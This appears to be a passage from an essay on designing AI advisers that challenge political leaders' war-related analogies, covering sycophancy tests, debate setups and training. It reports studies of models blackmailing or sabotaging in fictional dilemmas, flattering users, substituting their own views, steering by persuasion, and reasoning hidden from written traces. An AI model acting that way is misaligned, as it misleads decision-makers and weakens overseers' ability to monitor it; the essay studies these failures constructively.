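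When France appealed for help at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Matthew Ridgway, the head of the US Army, sent a team to Indochina and told Eisenhower how many divisions, ports and roads a war there would need. Eisenhower stayed out. He was already reluctant, and the British had refused to join in, so Ridgway may only have confirmed what the president suspected. Still, a general who warns that a war would take large resources from his own service is hard to dismiss as a dove, which fits Calvert's argument about biased advisers. Ridgway also gave Eisenhower figures that other officials could check, whereas no one could tell from the Israeli officer's forecast of a "confrontation" what to look for or what to move.

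The effect of a warning depends largely on what the leader wants to hear. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that the worldviews and political priorities of civilian leaders explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings, and that studies of the October 2023 attack have neglected this. In October 2026 Israeli journalists published documents indicating that Benjamin Netanyahu had received dozens of direct warnings from military and intelligence chiefs in the months before the attack, according to IsraelInfo's *Хроника проигнорированных предупреждений*. The warnings were not only about Gaza, and a prime minister who receives dozens has trouble telling which to take seriously, as does one whose devil's advocate objects to everything.

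Governments can at least make it safer to object, but doing so is slow, even after a catastrophe. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a report by the October Council, which represents victims' families and has been campaigning for a state inquiry. The council found in August 2026, based on accounts from soldiers, border lookouts and security officials, that personnel were still afraid to raise warnings.

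## How to design an AI adviser that challenges a leader

An AI adviser has no commanding officer to fear, and a government can question it a hundred times at little cost. This removes some of the reasons Israel's soldiers kept quiet, but the leader may still not want to hear the answer. At least six methods can make an AI adviser more likely to challenge a leader. Five change how people use the model, and the sixth changes how it is trained. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a head of government in a real crisis, so the evidence comes from ordinary users, students and test questions.

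### Hiding what the leader wants

The simplest design keeps the leader's preference out of the conversation. An aide opens a new chat with memory turned off, describes the crisis and asks which past cases resemble it, without mentioning what the leader hopes to do.

The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a profile of the user made models more likely to agree inappropriately, while a profile of someone else had little effect. So if the question has to include the leader's plan, an aide could attribute the plan to an unnamed third person, but should not call that person "a senior official", because models give more weight to claims from sources that sound credible.

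As chatbots remember more, it is becoming harder for leaders to hide their leaning from them. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how models should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the advice as working such information in silently or naturally where possible. This is helpful for most tasks. But a prime minister who has complained about the neighbour to the same chatbot for months has already revealed the leaning, and may not notice when it affects an answer.

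The design can also leave a leader's main concern unanswered. A prime minister who wants to send troops because the ally might collapse within days needs an answer to that fear, and the model may not provide one if the prompt leaves it out. Staff can get around this by saving the model's answer to the neutral question, then revealing the leaning and asking for the strongest objections to it. If the model now drops a case that it ranked first before, they can see that the leaning caused the change.

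### Searching widely before judging

Language models tend to accept the analogies they have already found, so a model that judges each one as it finds it may stop searching too early. It is better to collect many cases before judging any of them. Staff can ask for cases from several continents and periods, including some in which the threatened side fought, some in which it negotiated and some in which it did nothing. They can also ask models from different companies, which may overlook different cases.

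The longer a list of historical cases is, the more likely a leader is to find one that supports the option they already prefer. If a model names ten cases, and each independently has an even chance of supporting military action, a leader looking for support will almost certainly find it, because the chance that no case supports it is only 1 in 1,024. Someone therefore has to judge how well each case fits the current situation before the leader sees which option it favours.

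One way to do this is to describe each case only up to the moment of decision, leaving out what happened next and any verdict such as "appeasement failed". Recorded decisions had a large effect in the experiments on refund requests, so removing these labels could matter a lot. This will work best for obscure cases, because both people and AI models will recognise a famous one, such as the Munich conference, even without its ending.

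### Asking for differences as well as likenesses

Ernest May's rule of listing at least three likenesses and three differences is easy to build into an AI adviser's instructions, but it can be satisfied without learning anything. A model can produce three differences between any two events in seconds, and two lists of equal length look balanced even if only one item matters.

The instruction should therefore tell the adviser to ask how each difference affects the causes of the earlier outcome. For 1938, the adviser would first state why concessions failed, usually explained as Germany wanting more than it admitted. It would then ask of each difference whether concessions would still have failed if that difference had been present in 1938. The neighbour's lack of a navy probably doesn't affect the answer, but its repeated offers to accept autonomy for the province instead of annexation might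 reverse it.

Reasoning models sometimes invent causal patterns, and they could just as easily invent a fluent explanation of why a difference is unimportant. The adviser also has to examine every serious candidate analogy in the same way. Otherwise a leader could repeat Bundy's one-sided exercise by asking how the present differs from 1914 but not how it differs from 1938.

### Models that argue opposite cases

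A government can also give two copies of a model the same facts, tell one to argue for sending troops and the other to argue for talks, and show the leader both briefs. One of Alexander George's conditions for useful debate is that the advocates be evenly matched. The two copies would meet this condition better than most cabinets do, because they have the same information, skill and time.

The two models should work in separate conversations, because when Lamparth and colleagues had a model simulate players, the players hardly disagreed. A model that writes both sides of an argument may also make the weaker side easy to defeat.

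The briefs might help, since Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices, probably by supplying arguments they had missed. But the research on assigned dissent suggests that people engage less with a critic who is playing a part, as both models are here. Also, if nine-tenths of the evidence favours talks, two briefs of equal length and quality will make the question look closer than it is. Finally, the leader's leaning may affect which brief he or she judges better as much as it would have affected the choice of analogy.

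It may help to require each model to include in its brief the fact that would most damage its case. A brief for talks might include the caveat that the argument fails if the neighbour has moved field hospitals and ammunition to the border. Intelligence officers can check whether this has happened, whichever brief the prime minister prefers.

### A historian who does the matching

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* recommends that models propose analogies and people select among them. In government, a historian who has not heard what the leader wants could make the selection.

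Suppose the model proposes 20 cases, of which five are valid, and a historian accepts 80% of the valid cases and 20% of the invalid ones. On average the historian passes on four valid cases and three invalid ones, which raises precision, the share of cases that are valid, from 25% to 57%. If a second historian with the same skill works independently, and the leader sees only the cases both accept, precision rises to about 84%. But recall falls from 80% to 64%, so the leader would on average miss nearly two of the five valid cases. The real gain in precision would be smaller, because historians who trained on the same books will make some of the same mistakes.

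The case for having humans match past cases to present ones may also be weakening, because newer models seem much better at telling structural similarity from surface similarity. A historian still knows which lessons other historians dispute, and can tell a minister in person that a comparison is foolish. But a historian who works closely with the prime minister has the same reasons to please as any other adviser, and the prime minister may have chosen that historian for his or her views. Hiding the prime minister's leaning from the historian is as important as hiding it from the model, and probably harder.

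### Training a model not to flatter

Developers can now cheaply reduce many measurable faults in models, including sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent took one of ten faults, searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and checked the result on public tests. The best methods significantly reduced the faults they targeted. The improvements also held on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents found a fix for each of the ten faults without reducing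 the models' general abilities.

This is encouraging, but the method needs a test that measures the fault, and most sycophancy tests would miss a one-sided selection of accurate historical parallels.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence on how far such training carries over. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved:

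| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| An assistant resists very similar temptations | 15% |
| The same, and the assistant also explains its values | About 3% |
| A user faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice | About 1% |

The advice examples worked best, although they were the least similar to the test and contained only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of direct examples. Their quality mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

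None of these experiments measured sycophancy. If the result carries over to sycophancy, a developer should train the model on answers that explain why a leader who is about to risk a war needs to hear about 1914, rather than only on thousands of replies that correct a leader. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

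Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. This limitation is serious here because sycophancy seems to come partly from rewarding models for winning approval. A model could learn the reasons for candour and then learn from users' ratings that candour is not rewarded.

Anthropic was still cautious in December 2026, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which also showed narrow training failing to generalize, but it suggests that teaching models reasons has not solved the problem. A government should therefore not assume that a model trained to be candid about essays and medical questions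 will be candid about wars.

A developer's published intentions are even weaker evidence. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Model Spec that its model should act like "a firm sounding board", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. That April, it released its notoriously flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

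The Spec does offer governments one practical tool. OpenAI sets the outer limits on a model's behaviour, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. If a cabinet office built its own system on an OpenAI model, it would be the developer and the prime minister would be a user. The office could instruct the model always to present the best case against a proposed use of force, and the prime minister could not simply tell the model to stop. The prime minister could still order officials to change the instruction, but those officials would know about the order and might remember it.

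### Should the adviser follow wishes or weigh interests?

Political theorists distinguish representatives who act as delegates, doing what their voters want, from those who act as trustees, using their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke told voters in Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. Designers of an AI adviser face a similar choice. A delegate adviser would look for the best support for what the prime minister wants, while a trustee adviser would assess whether it is wise.

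Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when language models take on each role. They had GPT-4o invent 100 varied American voters, then asked four models about each voter and a series of policies. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be if the policy passed or failed. In one version, the model scored the short-term and long-term effects separately, and the researchers combined the scores:

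$$U = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

The trustee then voted for the option with the higher total. Suppose a model gives sending troops a score of 80 in the short term and 40 in the long term, and gives negotiating 30 and 60. If both periods count equally ($\alpha = 0.5$), sending troops wins by 60 to 45. If the short term gets a fifth of the weight ($\alpha = 0.2$), negotiating wins by 54 to 48. The result depends on a weight that somebody has to choose and on the model's guesses about the distant future.

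On policies with a strong expert consensus, such as limiting carbon emissions, trustees generally moved towards the experts. On contested policies, they moved towards whatever the model favoured when it answered for itself:

| Model | Delegate votes that matched the model's own view | Trustee votes that did, with most weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
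| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Most of the change came from voters whose politics differed from the models'. For invented Republicans, agreement with the model's own view rose from 19% to 62%, while for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. The voters were fictional and the models are now old, so these results can't show whether the trustees served anyone's real interests. But the pattern is worrying for historical analogies, because people disagree about whether a border crisis resembles 1938 or 1914, and on such contested questions a trustee adviser may replace the prime minister's bias with its own.

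It is also unclear whose interests the trustee should weigh. A war could help a prime minister win an election but harm the country. Fulay and colleagues studied people deciding for themselves, whereas a head of government decides for millions of others who did not ask for an AI's advice.

OpenAI's revised Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It asks the model to consider how the user might respond to new information or more time to think, and to raise those considerations. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

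For a leader's adviser, this could mean following the leader on goals while judging the facts independently. An elected prime minister may decide that keeping a promise to an ally is worth the risk of war, and a machine has no standing to overrule that decision. But whether the neighbour will stop at one province is a question of fact, and the prime minister's hopes don't change the answer. The hard cases involve both goals and facts, such as deciding how much uncertainty to accept before acting. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases like these.

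### The paired test

A government needs a way to tell whether any of these designs has worked. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a leader's wishes might influence its answers without appearing in the written reasoning. A paired test avoids this problem because it relies only on the answers.

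Staff write one description of a crisis and make two copies. They add a sentence to one saying that the leader wants to act, and a sentence to the other saying that the leader wants to hold back. They ask for ten analogies each time, and someone who does not know which copy produced which list counts how many favour action. If $s_{\text{act}}$ and $s_{\text{hold}}$ are the shares that do, the result is

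$$D = s_{\text{act}} - s_{\text{hold}}$$

If seven of the ten analogies favour action when the leader wants to act, and three of the ten favour it when the leader wants to hold back, $D$ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An adviser whose choice of analogies doesn't depend on the leader's leaning scores zero, apart from chance variation.

In a single test, an adviser that chose each analogy's side by tossing a coin would produce a gap of at least 0.4, in either direction, about 12% of the time. With 20 lists for each leaning, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Adding a third copy with no stated leaning shows which leaning influences the adviser more. If the neutral share is also 0.7, the adviser is yielding only to leaders who want to hold back.

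A score of zero does not prove that the analogies are any good. Here are five invented advisers in a crisis where, let us assume, the best evidence favours caution:

| Adviser | Favour action when the leader wants to act | Favour action when the leader wants to hold back | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the leader | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Opposes the leader | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | −0.4 |
| Sees Hitler everywhere | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
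| Picks at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Matches causes well | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 |

The last three get the same score, although only one of them is worth consulting. The test meets two of Li and colleagues' three conditions for sycophancy, because it supplies a cue and detects a shift towards it, but it can't measure the quality of either answer. To measure quality, a government would need historians to rate the analogies without knowing the leaning, or past crises in which the opponent's motives later became known.

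Counting cases also doesn't capture differences in emphasis. An adviser could give both leaders five cases on each side, but spend a page on each case the leader would welcome and a line on each of the others. Because a model may recognise a test, some of the descriptions used in it should come from real requests that staff have sent.

### One crisis from start to finish

The border crisis illustrates how the designs might work together. The neighbour has massed 90,000 troops and demands a province of the small ally, where many people speak the neighbour's language. It has also offered talks. The prime minister wants to send 20,000 soldiers.

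1. Before anyone consults a model, the prime minister writes down this leaning and what would change it, and seals the note. The note reads: "Send the troops, unless there is good evidence that they would settle for less than the province."
2. An aide who has not seen the note describes the crisis. The troops, the demand and the offer of talks are known. Whether the neighbour has moved supplies forward is unclear. That it wants the whole country is only presumed. A colleague who favours talks checks the wording.
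3. Staff run a paired test on this description, and the model scores 0.4. They therefore leave the leaning out.
4. The model lists 15 cases, nearly all from Europe. The aide asks again for other regions and gets several more, including two that nobody in the office had thought of.
5. The model states what would have to be true today for each case to fit. Four of its entries are in the table below.
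6. Two models in separate conversations argue for troops and for talks, and each names the fact that would most damage its case.
7. A historian who has not seen the note chooses which cases the prime minister will read about.

| Case | What happened | It fits if |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Britain and France conceded territory, and Germany took more | The neighbour wants more than the province |
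| July 1914 | Each side's mobilisation alarmed the others | The neighbour fears an attack |
| Kuwait, 1961 | Iraq claimed Kuwait, Britain sent troops, and no invasion came | The neighbour is ready to attack but can be deterred |
| Beagle Channel, 1978 | Argentina nearly attacked Chile over some islands, then accepted mediation by the Pope | The neighbour would welcome a way to back down |

The advocate of troops relies on Kuwait, which seems to show that a quick deployment works. The historian removes that analogy because some scholars doubt that Iraq ever intended to invade, in which case there was nothing to deter. The historian keeps Munich and the Beagle Channel, and points out that they differ mainly in whether the neighbour would accept less than it has demanded. An offer of mediation would help test that within days.

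The prime minister reads two pages, then reveals the plan to the model and asks for the strongest objection. The model replies that 20,000 soldiers would need three weeks to arrive, so announcing the deployment now would alarm the neighbour long before the soldiers could protect anyone. The prime minister still thinks the crisis looks like 1938, but decides to propose a mediator and prepare the force at home. The troops will deploy if the neighbour rejects mediation or moves its field hospitals forward.

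This could still be a mistake, since the neighbour might use the talks to finish its preparations. The prime minister still doesn't know what the neighbour wants, but now has a question that diplomats and intelligence officers can investigate instead of an argument about Hitler. The consultation took perhaps two days, which a leader will not always have. It also came before any public commitment. A prime minister who had promised troops on television the night before might well have read the same two pages and sent the troops anyway.

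### An adviser that always objects

A government that tries hard to remove flattery from an AI adviser could end up with one that objects to everything. Preference training can magnify a slight preference for correction just as it magnifies one for agreement. Leaders would soon ignore such an adviser, as they have ignored human critics whose job was to object.

The paired test would expose a reflexive critic, because such an adviser would score below zero. Developers can also include many cases in which the leader is right, and penalise needless objections as well as needless agreement.

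### A leader who asks a different machine

Procedures can't stop a leader who dislikes the official system's answer from asking a public chatbot on their phone. People seem to dislike harsh advisers more than they want extra flattery, so an adviser that challenges a leader should avoid sounding accusatory. It could begin with what the leader is trying to achieve, and help carry out the decision once the leader has made it.

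Governments can also make switching more visible. The official system could print on each briefing how many times someone asked the question and how many of the answers supported the plan. The cabinet would then know if, for example, only one of six answers was favourable. The briefing could also go to several ministers, so that a leader who prefers a friendlier chatbot's analogy has to defend it to people who have read the official one. None of this would restrain leaders who consult nobody else, although they probably need it most.

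### Steering by a persuasive machine

An AI adviser persuasive enough to talk a leader out of a bad war could also talk them out of a good decision. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. It would be unwise to assume that leaders are immune, although giving to charity is very different from going to war, and heads of government have more practice than most people at resisting persuasion and staff who can check claims.

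The paired test would not detect a model that steered every leader towards negotiation, because that model would score zero. Staff would also have to ask it neutral questions and compare its answers with those of other companies' models and with historians' judgement.

A government can also limit how the adviser makes its case. It could let the model list historical cases, their differences from the present and facts to check, but not recommend a decision or discuss one at length with the leader. This would make the model less persuasive, though it could still steer the leader through its choice of what to list. It would also lose some of the benefit, because a challenge is useless if it never changes anyone's mind. The best safeguard is probably to favour reasons that other people can verify, such as Ridgway's figures for a war in Indochina.

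Verification requires people who have not all heard the same argument. If one model briefs the prime minister, drafts the foreign minister's memorandum and helps the historian choose among the cases, all three may agree because they relied on the same model, yet each will seem to confirm the others. A government could keep at least one of them away from the model until the others have written down their views.
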